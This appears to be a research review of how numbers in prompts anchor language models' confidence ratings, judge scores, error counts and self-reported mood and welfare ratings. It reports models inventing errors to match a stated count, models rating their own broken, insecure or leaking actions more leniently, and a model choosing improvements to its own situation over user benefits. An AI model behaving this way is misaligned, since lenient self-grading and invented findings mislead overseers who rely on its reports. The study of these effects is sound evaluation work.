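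The verbal categories were more sensitive to whose answer it was, but they did better in some ways. When the answer was in the model's own turn, categories gave a lower calibration error than percentages in five of the six open models, although that comparison depends on the researchers' decision to space the seven categories evenly from 0 to 1. In Kumaran's study, Gemma 4 31B's category ratings varied enough to analyse even on the questions where its numbers were nearly all 100. But neither format was consistently better across the four models.

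Some prompts that ask for a category still include numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), like Kumaran's, gives a numeric range beside each class. The category lists used by Xia and colleagues and by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contain no numbers, so their results are better evidence of how models state confidence when the prompt doesn't supply any.

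Whether the model has to solve the problem in the same reply may also matter. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the directions in a model's activations that correspond to high stated confidence and to high accuracy. When Qwen2.5-7B only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. When it had to give a rating and then solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. The rating came before any answer in both cases, so Qwen2.5-7B, unlike Gemma 3, could not use information stored after the answer.

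### Example values and planted percentages

The most direct test of anchoring would keep the scale and wording fixed and either change only an example value or insert an arbitrary percentage before the confidence question. Several studies come close to this test.

Miao and Ungar added notes to their confidence question to get a wide spread of ratings. One note told the model to keep its confidence below 20 for most problems, and based on a pilot, they expected ratings of 10 to 20%. Another described 40 to 70 as appropriate for most answers, and they expected 45 to 60%. These numbers are instructions, so a model that gives 15 after the first note is doing as it was told. A note with no numbers told the model to be very cautious and give low confidence. The expected range was 20 to 40% with this note and 95 to 100% without any note, so words alone can lower ratings a great deal.

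Sometimes a model gives a rating only when the prompt includes an example. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes trials of several templates on a model with 2 billion parameters that answers questions about images. A template with a placeholder for the number produced no confidence ratings in five attempts, while one with a completed example, "Answer: pizza Confidence: 85", produced a rating every time. Removing the example might leave a model like this with no ratings to compare, so a more practical test is to change the number in the example. If the model gave many 85s after an example of 85 and many 45s after an example of 45, it would be copying.

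*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly. Its researchers compared different example scores on a scale from 0 to 10 while designing their prompts. For base models, they chose two examples, with scores of 5 and 6 in one prompt and 4 and 5 in another. For instruction-tuned models, they used one example with a score of 2. Such a comparison can also measure anchoring if it reports the average rating after each example and the rating from an unanchored control.

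The experiments on scales, wording and ownership did not vary an example value in this way or insert a random percentage before the confidence question, so they provide no direct test of anchoring in these models. The scale results can't replace that test, because moving the lower end to 60 changes what every number on the scale means, and changing an example from 60 to 90 does not. A model whose answers cluster near 100 on every scale might ignore an example of 60 or might copy it.

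## Do earlier scores and suggested counts change the marks a model gives?

Prompts that ask a model for marks tend to contain more numbers than confidence questions do. They may include a pass mark, marked examples or the score from the previous round. Many judge models give lower marks when they see earlier failing scores, and telling a model how many errors a text contains can almost determine how many it reports. But nearly all the evidence comes from judges marking texts they did not write. The studies below in which models judged their own work did not supply a score.

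### Scoring once and scoring in a loop

A judge model may score a finished text once, or it may be part of a loop that keeps revising the text. In *Self-Refine* (2023), the same model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it until it meets a stopping condition. *RubricRefine* (2026) adds a score to this kind of loop. A model rates each draft of a program from 1 to 10 and gives feedback for the next draft. The loop stops when a draft scores 10 or when it reaches its round limit or patience limit. Scoring a draft too low therefore adds an unnecessary round, and scoring it too high can let a faulty program through.

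The scoring step in *RubricRefine* takes only the current draft and the rubric as input, so the previous score cannot act as an anchor. If a loop runs as one long conversation instead, every earlier score stays in the context when the model gives the next one.

### A failing score from an earlier round

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested what happens when a judge sees an earlier score. They wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote one answer to each task, and the researchers screened the answers for moderate to good quality. Eight judge models then scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

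- with no information about earlier rounds;
- with a notice that the text was a revision;
- with the notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4.0.

Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 gave a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

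| Judge model | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
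| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for seven of the eight judges, though the fall was tiny for two of them. The change did not shrink steadily with model size. Among the three Llama models, the smallest moved most and the middle one least. The intervals show how much the result depends on which texts the researchers chose, because repeating a text 100 times reveals little about other texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the widest interval, so the change in its scores probably varied widely between texts.

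The effect on pass rates depends on how many scores were already close to 4.0. Llama-3.2-3B's average fell more than three times as far as Gemma-2-9B's, but its pass rate fell less. The increases for the last two Llama models could be due to chance.

Code review scores barely changed, falling by an average of 0.05, while scores for the other three kinds of task fell by an average of 0.28 to 0.34. Kapetanovic and colleagues also checked whether scores fell only because they started near 5 and had little room to rise. Of the 60 combinations of judge and text with an original average between 3.0 and 4.5, 50 fell, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23, so a lack of room to rise can't fully explain the result.

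### Was it the number that lowered the scores?

The third condition supplies an earlier score, but it also adds an attempt number and changes the layout, so the figures in the table measure the effect of the whole block. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave an average mark of 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 with the revision notice alone and 4.36 with the full block. The notice therefore accounted for about a third of the fall on that text, but these results can't separate the effects of the attempt number, the earlier score and the layout on the rest.

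To test whether the size of an earlier score matters, Kapetanovic and colleagues tried scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 with the same creative-writing text and recorded GPT-4.1's probabilities for the first digit of its mark. With no extra information, the model gave 5 a probability of 93%. When the prompt included the block containing an earlier score, it gave 4 a probability of almost 100%, whichever score was used. They describe this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the block matters but the value of the score hardly does. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models hardly responded.

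The first-digit test is weak evidence that the value of the earlier score doesn't matter. GPT-4.1's marks averaged 4.36 even though nearly all of them began with a 4, so it must have been giving decimals, and a test of the first digit can't show whether those decimals changed with the earlier score.

GPT-4.1 also behaved differently on a second text, a summary that the researchers used to test remedies. There, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new mark by 0.27 points. A straight line through the results runs from about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 to about 4.2 after 3.9, so the earlier score could decide whether the summary passed. This is close to what the simple model of anchoring from the first section predicts. The unanchored mark was 4.245 and the earlier scores averaged 2.475, so a pull of 0.267 gives

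$$0.733 \times 4.245 + 0.267 \times 2.475 \approx 3.77,$$

and the observed average was 3.82. On this text, the whole fall could be an ordinary pull toward the number. On the creative-writing text, the judge may have been responding mainly to the news that an earlier version had failed. With one text for each pattern, it is impossible to say which is more typical.

Earlier scores above the pass mark would help separate the two explanations. If an earlier score pulls the new mark toward it, a text that normally gets 4.2 should get a higher mark after an earlier score of 4.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues left such scores out because a text that has passed would not return for another round.

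### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers tried two remedies on that summary. In one, they warned GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notices. In the other, they told it to analyze the text step by step, one criterion at a time, before scoring it.

| Prompt | Mark without the block | Mark with the block | Change | Rise in mark per extra point in the earlier score |
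|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Neither remedy reduced the total change. The warning stopped the mark from following the value of the earlier score, but the mark still fell by nearly half a point when the block was present. An evaluator who compared only high and low earlier scores would have concluded that the warning worked.

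The change was larger with step-by-step reasoning partly because that prompt raised the mark given without the block. With the block present, the mark was almost the same as with the standard prompt. The stronger dependence on the earlier score is harder to discount, and it does not support the idea that more reasoning makes a judge independent.

### Wrong labels from an earlier classifier

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted each case into one of three categories, and an older classifier had got 222 cases wrong and 219 right.

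For each of the 222 errors, the prompt gave GPT-4.1 the classifier's wrong label as the earlier result. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors with no extra information, 23.0% with the revision notice alone and 11.3% with the full block. The notice alone didn't lower the correction rate, so something else in the block must have caused the drop.

For the other 219 cases, the researchers chose a wrong label and presented it as the earlier result. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, while its agreement with the wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. These changes are almost the same size, which suggests that the model moved toward the label it saw. Learning that an earlier round had gone wrong would not explain a shift toward that specific label.

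The warning worked better here than on the summary. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 cases was 74.4% with and without the wrong label, although the uncertainty is about five points either way. But on the 222 errors, the label cut the correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5% despite the warning. So a remedy that works for one task may fail on another, even with the same judge.

The labels are categories, so this does not test numeric anchoring. As with the random scores, GPT-4.1 could not have known that the researchers had chosen wrong labels.

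### Saying how many errors to find

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, studied the effect of telling a model how many grammatical errors a text contains. The texts were 123 short passages from essays by learners of English, and a human annotator had marked three to seven errors in each. Six models listed the errors they found and then gave the total.

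If the annotator had marked $N$ errors, one prompt gave the count as exactly $N-2$, another as exactly $N+2$, and a third gave the true count. The other two gave no number: one asked whether there were any errors, and the other stated only that there were errors. The anchoring index is the difference between the totals after the high and low numbers, divided by four.

Yang scored the totals with a measure called Count-F1. For a reported total $\hat{N}$, it equals

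$$\frac{2\min(\hat{N}, N)}{\hat{N} + N}.$$

If a text has four errors and a model reports six, the model scores 8/10, or 0.8, even if all six are imaginary. Yang therefore also checked whether the errors the model listed matched the annotator's. The score for this, called the match score in the table, gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to finding every error.

| Model | Average excess over the true count, no number given | Anchoring index | Count-F1, no number / true number | Match score, no number / true number |
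|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | 0.94 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.99 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | 0.90 | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.99 | 0.28 / 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.25 / 0.34 |

The GPT and Claude models nearly always reported as many errors as the prompt specified. GPT-5.4 listed about seven errors too many without a count and almost exactly the right number when told the correct count, but the shorter list did not match the annotator's any better. In one passage, GPT-4o found one real error when given no number. When told there were six, it repeated that error and added five that did not exist, including four supposed spaces before punctuation marks. In another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5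 listed 11 errors when given no number and two when told there were two.

The number sometimes changed accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's match score nearly doubled when the prompt gave the true count, and all six models scored best when the number was too low. A low number probably makes a model list only the errors it is surest of, which this score rewards. In Yang's second test, the models rewrote 83 passages, and software compared their corrections with those of two annotators. Giving the true count raised Count-F1 by an average of 0.22 and the match score by only 0.04.

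An index of 0.9 is as high as those for invented commodities, but it can't be interpreted the same way, because the prompt stated as fact that the text contained exactly six errors and asked the model to list them all. A student told this by a teacher would also keep looking until they had six. Yang points out that the experiment can't separate anchoring from following instructions, and the same is true of any grading prompt that states how many faults to find. In either case, it is still a failure if the model fabricates errors to reach the number.

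The two Gemini models mostly ignored the number, but they also missed many errors, so their low index is not a sign of accuracy.

### Suggested scores

A suggested score can influence a model much less than a suggested count. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had three models review 98 health research papers and score them from 1 to 4, with each of the four scores supplied in turn as a guide. The final score matched the guide in 31.9% of cases. A model that ignored the guide and always gave a paper the same score would have matched it in 25% of cases, because one of the four guides would equal that score. The correlation between guide and final score was 0.32, so the guide had an effect, but the models usually gave a different score.

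When the researchers supplied the average score from human experts, the models agreed with the experts more often. For the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, agreement rose from 64% to 84%. Some of that gain is inevitable when the prompt contains the answer. The written reviews also changed. When a score that had been too low rose to match the experts', the review usually mentioned more strengths and fewer weaknesses. The supplied score may have changed the model's assessment of the paper, or the model may have adopted the score and written reasons to fit it.

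### Examples with marks

Many grading prompts show the judge model an answer that already has a mark. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Li, Dou and colleagues gave five judges a single reference answer with a mark from 1 to 5. When the mark was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give other answers similar marks. Adding a reference with the full mark of 5 changed 35 to 49% of the scores compared with using no reference, but it also gave some of the best agreement with human graders.

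The experiment does not isolate the effect of the printed mark, because each mark came with a different reference answer. The benchmarks supplied the answers marked 5, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the rest. An answer that deserves a 2 is worse than one that deserves a 5, so the judge could have used the answer itself as a standard. Attaching different marks to the same answer would separate the effect of the mark from the effect of the answer.

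Li and colleagues also replaced the digits in the scale with letter grades or Roman numerals. This changed between 18 and 37% of scores, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Agreement with human graders rose for some judges and fell for others, though the change should have been consistent if the printed digits mattered a great deal. Listing the same five descriptions from highest to lowest changed 20 to 46% of scores. Some scores might also have changed if the researchers had run the same prompt twice, so the labels may not account for all of the changes.

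Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found that showing a judge one marked example raised its accuracy at picking the best of four answers from 71.7% to between 72.4 and 73.8%. The benefit disappeared when they averaged eight scores for each answer. The judge saw the same example for all four answers, and accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest score, so a one-point drop in every score would not have changed the accuracy.

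Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026), in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, used Llama models to rate applicants' interview answers from 1 to 7. Giving the models one low, one medium and one high scored example improved agreement with human raters. Agreement was lower with examples from only one end of the scale than with a balanced set. With four or more examples, the ratings were strongly biased toward the last example's mark.

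Examples can shift a model's judgments even when they contain no numbers. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, showed Llama-3.1-8B four examples of accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. With three acceptances and one rejection, the model accepted 86% of new answers, while human annotators accepted 56.5%. With one acceptance and three rejections, it accepted 58%, so seeing more rejections than acceptances did not make it too strict. A second set of questions gave the same pattern. The examples with three acceptances also had a different mix of questions, which may account for some of the difference.

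Llama-3.1-8B was also the judge that barely responded to earlier scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment. The tasks were different, but supplied numbers can evidently sway a judge in one test even if they barely affect it in another.

### A judge's own earlier marks

When a model gives several marks in one reply, its earlier marks can act as anchors for the later ones. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its marks for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

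They attribute this to anchoring on the first mark. Another explanation is that GPT-4 formed one overall impression and expressed it four times, which would produce the same correlation even in separate conversations. Changing the order is a better test. The rank correlation between GPT-3.5's coherence marks and the experts' was 0.400 when it rated coherence first and 0.368 when it rated coherence last. The earlier marks may therefore have made the later one slightly worse.

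Other systems wrote these summaries, whereas *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a model reviewing its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, Song inserted five errors into each, and the same model then searched for them. A second review in the same session, with the first still visible, scored 21.7% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly different from the fresh-session score.

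So the earlier review may have been more of a problem than the model's memory of writing the piece. The study is small, though, and Song later excluded one run of the single-review condition because its records could not be verified. The reviews listed errors rather than giving scores, so the study offers little evidence about the effect of numbers.

### Easier marks for its own work

A model may also mark its own work too kindly when the prompt contains no number that could influence the mark. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as changing a program or forwarding an email. The action appeared either in the user's message in a fresh conversation or in the model's own turn, as something it had just done. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes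 rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when asked after the leak had appeared in its own turn.

The bias was strongest for bad work. In a test with fixes for real software bugs, ratings from a fresh conversation separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own fix in the next turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply, mainly because it rated broken fixes higher. In another test, with planted instructions to write insecure code, a model was up to five times as likely to approve its own insecure change.

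Ratings depended on where the work appeared in the conversation and, in most tests, on whether the model had actually produced it. Average ratings stayed within about half a point whether the prompt attributed the work to the model, another model or nobody. In the coding tests, the bias largely disappeared when researchers put another model's code in the same position. A developer who tests a self-grading system with ready-made examples could therefore miss the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that an answer's position had a similar effect on stated confidence.

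This distortion is separate from anchoring, because the scale and all the other numbers are the same in both versions of the prompt. In a revision loop, the two can occur together and work in opposite directions. Suppose a draft deserves a 6 out of 10, the model adds a point because the draft is its own, and an earlier score of 3 then pulls the mark a quarter of the way toward it. The result is $0.75 \times 7 + 0.25 \times 3 = 6$, which looks like an accurate mark. Deleting the earlier score would remove the anchor but raise the mark to 7, which is less accurate. Moving the draft to a fresh conversation would remove both distortions and leave the mark at 6, so comparing the loop with a fresh conversation would show no difference. To measure the pull of the earlier score on self-grading, an experiment has to leave the draft where it is and change only that score.

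## What do a model's ratings of its own mood, traits and welfare measure?

Ratings of mood and welfare can't be checked against a known correct answer, so researchers test whether they stay the same when the question changes and whether they match the model's internal activations. Anthropic's 2026 system cards include both kinds of test. The most detailed comparison with activations used much smaller models, whose ratings bore little relation to the state researchers had measured before asking.

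### How Anthropic collects welfare ratings

Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 conduct the interviews of Claude Mythos 5.1, which covered 41 questions on topics such as not remembering the conversation afterwards and having no legal rights. Mythos 5.1 gave a rating only when a question concerned something potentially negative about its situation. Its average rating of 4.41 out of 7 therefore describes its attitude to those aspects of its situation, not its mood at the time, which is what Martorell and Bianchi asked about.

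Other Claude models had similar averages: 4.38 for Opus 4.8, 4.43 for Mythos Preview and 4.66 for Opus 5. In three further interviews, Mythos 5.1 could read internal documents and ask a researcher questions, and it rated its situation 5 each time.

In its April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead had Claude Opus 4.6 interview the model about 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation. At the end of each interview, Mythos Preview summed up its view, suggested an improvement, and rated its sentiment and its uncertainty on 7-point scales. It rated its sentiment as mildly negative in 43.2% of cases, neutral in 20.9% and mildly positive in 33.8%. Only 2.1% of the ratings were more extreme.

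If "mildly negative" means 3 and "mildly positive" means 5, these percentages give an average of about 3.9, just below neutral. The September figure for the same model is 4.43, just above neutral. The questions and the interviewer had changed, and either could explain the difference. This gap of about half a point is larger than the 0.28 between the highest and lowest of the four September averages. Whether a Claude model scores as mildly positive or mildly negative may therefore depend on which aspects of its situation the company asks about. Comparisons between models that answered the same questions are safer.

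### What the cards test

To test whether a biased interviewer could shift the ratings, Anthropic told some interviewers to lead the model in a positive direction and others in a negative one. Mythos 5.1's average ratings differed by 0.69 points between the two groups, compared with 0.85 for Mythos 5 and 0.58 for Opus 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as robust on this basis. The test was deliberately harsh, but the 0.69-point difference is more than twice the spread between the four models' averages.

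A judge model also scored how consistent Mythos 5.1's positions were across repeated interviews. The average was 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means "essentially the same position". This score concerns the views the model expressed in words, so it is weak evidence of how stable the model's numerical ratings were.

The April card includes two tests of wording, neither of which used the 7-point ratings. In the first, Anthropic rewrote 90 questions about the model's circumstances to sound more positive and read the model's activations just before it replied. Signs of sadness and joy barely changed. In the second, Anthropic had the model choose between an improvement to its own situation and a small benefit to a user, such as saving a few hours of work. Mythos Preview chose the improvement 59% of the time when asked plainly. When the prompt attributed the question to Anthropic's model welfare team,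 the share rose to 83% or 91% (the card contains both figures). The ranking of the models stayed the same under every framing, which is another reason to trust comparisons more than absolute levels.

All these tests changed the interviewer or the words, and none of them changed the rating scale or its labels.

### What a pull toward the scale could do

The simple model from the first section shows why this matters. Suppose that one of the three labelled numbers on the scale pulled the ratings of Mythos 5.1 a fifth of the way toward itself. The average without that pull would then have been:

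| Number that pulls | Reported average | Average without the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1, highly negative | 4.41 | 5.26 |
| 4, neutral | 4.41 | 4.51 |
| 7, highly positive | 4.41 | 3.76 |

A pull toward 4 can make an attitude look milder than it is, but only a pull toward a higher number, such as 7, could make a negative attitude look positive. Evaluators concerned about anchoring therefore need to know which number attracts the answers and how strongly.

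The April ratings are slight evidence about whether the neutral label, a printed 4, attracted answers. Nearly all were 3, 4 or 5, as they would be if it did. But 4 was the least common of the three, which would be surprising if the model were copying the printed 4. The label could still have moved ratings closer to 4, turning some 2s into 3s and some 6s into 5s. The ratings may also have clustered around 4 because the model had mild attitudes or a habit of giving mild ratings.

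### Measuring a mood before asking about it

Martorell and Bianchi compared models' self-ratings with an internal measure of the same state, taken before and after the question. They used three Llama models, four Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Sixty conversations were about everyday topics such as meal planning. The other 40 were about topics chosen to bring out a particular state, such as a rejected job application or a backlog of data entry.

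The internal measure was a set of probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To build the wellbeing probe, the researchers had a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once with an instruction to be happy and once with an instruction to be sad. They averaged the activations in each set of answers and took the difference. If $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are the two averages, the probe is a direction $v$ in the space of activations:

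$$v \propto \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Var}^{+} + \mathrm{Var}^{-}\right)}.$$

The division applies to each coordinate separately and stops a few highly variable coordinates from dominating. The probe's score for any later activation $h$ is $h \cdot v$, which is higher when the activation more closely resembles those from the happy answers.

A probe built this way might pick up something other than mood, so the researchers ran two checks that did not involve ratings. In the first, they added the direction to a model's activations while it wrote a reply, a technique called steering, and another model judged which of two replies seemed happier, more interested and so on. The judge chose the reply steered toward that state in 63 to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state, where chance is 50%. In the second, they told the models to reply in, for example,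 the happiest or saddest way possible, then removed the instruction and applied the probe to the reply. The probe's scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and state, and significantly in 31.

### The rating follows the state after the question

After every turn, the models rated each state from 0 to 9. If the ratings followed the states that the probes measured, ratings and probe scores should have risen and fallen together over a conversation. On average, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose between the first turn and the tenth, while the probe scores for all three fell. Impulsivity was the only state for which both rose.

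The ratings and probe scores could still have agreed from turn to turn after the researchers adjusted for these trends. The table shows how closely the ratings followed the probe scores at several points. An association of 0.10 means that when the probe score was one standard deviation higher, the rating was on average 0.10 standard deviations higher.

| Where the researchers read the probe | Association with the rating, range over the four states |
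|---|---|
| Average over the response before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Start of the response before the question | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Start of the next ordinary response, with no rating question | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Start of the answer to a question about response length | 0.01 to 0.07 |

Before the question, the association was positive and significant in 13 of the 32 combinations, where the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14). After the question, it was positive and significant in 19, where the probe explained an average of 13.6% (a correlation of about 0.37). Both averages cover only the combinations with a positive, significant association, so the association across all 32 is weaker.

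These ratings are meant to measure the model's state before it reads the question, but they contain very little information about that state. They contain more information about the model's state after it has read the question, although most of the variation in the ratings still comes from something else.

This result also complicates Anthropic's (2026) comparison of numeric sentiment ratings with emotion probes in the June card for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic read the probes after the question, so even a strong correlation would not show that the rating reflected the model's state during the preceding conversation. According to Martorell and Bianchi, the correlations were at most moderate.

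### Disturbance without a known anchor

The rating question itself changed the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Martorell and Bianchi measured this by comparing the scores at the start of the model's answer to the rating question with those at the start of its next ordinary response. The two positions follow the same conversation and differ only in the last user message.

A question about the length of the previous response also displaced them by a median of 3.1. So asking a model about its happiness disturbs the probed state no more than asking it to rate something mundane.

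The rating question changed the order of the scores as well as shifting them. A shift of the same amount in every score would have been harmless, because it would have preserved the order. Scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary responses had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between scores at the start of an ordinary response and at the start of an answer to the rating question was only 0.12.

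These results are not evidence of anchoring, because the displacements are changes in activations, not in answers, and the median ignores their direction. The numbers in the prompt may have contributed to the displacements, because both questions asked for a rating "from 0 to 9". To test this, the researchers would have needed to ask the questions without numbers or with different ones.

A uniform pull toward one number also could not explain why the ratings followed the earlier state so poorly, because it would not change their correlation with the probe. Earlier ratings could not have acted as anchors, because the researchers had deleted them from the conversation.

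### One rating for several states

A good rating of wellbeing should track wellbeing more closely than it tracks focus. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, the rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and rating. The wellbeing rating met this standard most often, in five of the eight models. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, its association was 0.77 with the probe for interest and only 0.10 with the probe for wellbeing.

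The probes did not all measure the same thing. Their scores before the question had a slightly negative average correlation with one another (−0.10), while the four ratings had a positive one (0.23). The models may have formed a general impression of how well things were going and used it for every rating, as GPT-4 may have done when it scored news summaries.

That impression may not be about the model. The researchers also had the models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed, and the association between these ratings and the models' self-ratings was 0.27 to 0.38. The association was only slightly higher, at 0.31 to 0.44, when the models instead rated "the assistant" in the third person, which is arguably the same subject as the self-ratings. A cheerful conversation could raise all these ratings even if none of them were based on the model's own state.

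Larger models did a little better at keeping their ratings of themselves distinct from their ratings of the user, and the question disturbed their probe scores slightly less. But their ratings did not follow the earlier state more closely or become more specific to the matching probe.

### Evidence that the ratings use internal states

Steering provides the best evidence that the ratings depend on a model's internal states. Martorell and Bianchi left the conversation unchanged and steered the models along the probe for the state they were rating. Ratings moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. Going from negative to positive steering raised the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on the 0–9 scale, depending on the state. The activations that the probes measure can therefore affect the rating, which would be hard to explain if models chose their ratings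 from the conversation text alone.

But a steered model could give a high happiness rating without examining its own state. The first check on the probes showed that steering a model toward happiness makes its replies sound happier, and a high happiness rating is one more happy-sounding reply. As a partial control, the researchers steered the two smallest Llama models in 20 random directions. The probe direction moved the rating more than any random direction did in four of eight cases, so the effect is partly specific to the probes.

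Steering also changes the model while it is answering the question, so it shows that the rating can depend on the model's state at that moment, but not that the model can look back at an earlier state. This fits the earlier finding that ratings follow the later state. The model could in principle retrieve information about its earlier state from the earlier text, as Gemma 3 27B did with its stored confidence, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it did.

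Anthropic has some related evidence from Mythos Preview, a far more capable model. It asked the model 450 open questions about its circumstances, then compared emotion probes with a judge model's reading of the answers. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for how positive or negative the answer was, so internal activations and written emotion agreed to some extent. Anthropic warns that the probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, and mostly reflect the current passage rather than a lasting mood.

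### How far the small-model results reach

Martorell and Bianchi tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, all compressed to 4-bit form, which may have affected both the probes and the ratings. The conversations were short, in English and with a simulated user. The models had to answer immediately, so the results may not apply to a model that reasons first. Anthropic collects its ratings at the end of long interviews about the model's circumstances, which is very different from suddenly asking for a digit in the middle of an unrelated conversation.

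The probes also have limits, because they may measure the emotion a response expresses and not a separate internal state. The researchers reply that a rating is a poor measure of mood if it doesn't even follow the mood of the model's last response. That seems right for a question about how the model feels "right now", but a deeper, slower-changing attitude could exist without showing up in such a probe.

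The later association could also look stronger than it is, because the model computes the rating from the same activations that the researchers used for the later probe score. These activations may already represent the number the model is about to give, so some of the 13.6% may come from the probe detecting a high or low rating rather than from the rating reporting a mood.

### Questionnaires about traits and welfare

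Psychologists usually measure a trait with many questionnaire items rather than a single rating, so that errors in individual answers partly cancel out. For a model, this helps only if its answers depend on what the items mean.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave models a welfare questionnaire about states such as autonomy and purpose in life. The answers changed when they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. In the same study, models' stated preferences often agreed with their choices in a virtual environment, which is evidence in favour of self-reports. But stating a preference for one topic over another only requires a comparison, so a model can do it accurately without using a numerical rating scale consistently.

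Martorell and Bianchi cite other researchers who found similar problems with questionnaires. In some experiments, models' answers depended on the order and labelling of the options. In others, models gave more socially desirable answers when they could tell that someone was assessing their personality. These problems may be smaller in larger models, which gave more reliable personality scores in another study that Martorell and Bianchi cite, of models with 8 to 540 billion parameters.

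Reliable scores can still mislead if the model has learned the questionnaire. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models could adjust their answers to well-known questionnaires to reach a score the researchers specified. To score high on extraversion, for example, a model has to follow the scoring rules by agreeing that it is talkative and disagreeing that it is reserved. Researchers often treat such consistency between items as a sign that a questionnaire measures a real trait, but a model can also produce it by aiming for a score.

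A model that reaches a target score given in the prompt is following an instruction, not anchoring. The result also doesn't show that models adjust their answers to reach a particular score without being told to. But it does mean that coherent answers are weak evidence of a trait, and that a number mentioned before a questionnaire could in principle shift all the answers coherently.

### Could training have supplied the answer?

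Mythos 5.1 itself raised the most common objection to its ratings, pointing out in 93.9% of its interview responses that it might be answering positively only because of its training. In 89.8%, it described its own reports as unreliable because its introspection is weak. Anthropic doubts that these remarks come from advanced self-awareness. The model's training data may include discussions of this problem, in which case its doubts are no more independent of training than its ratings are.

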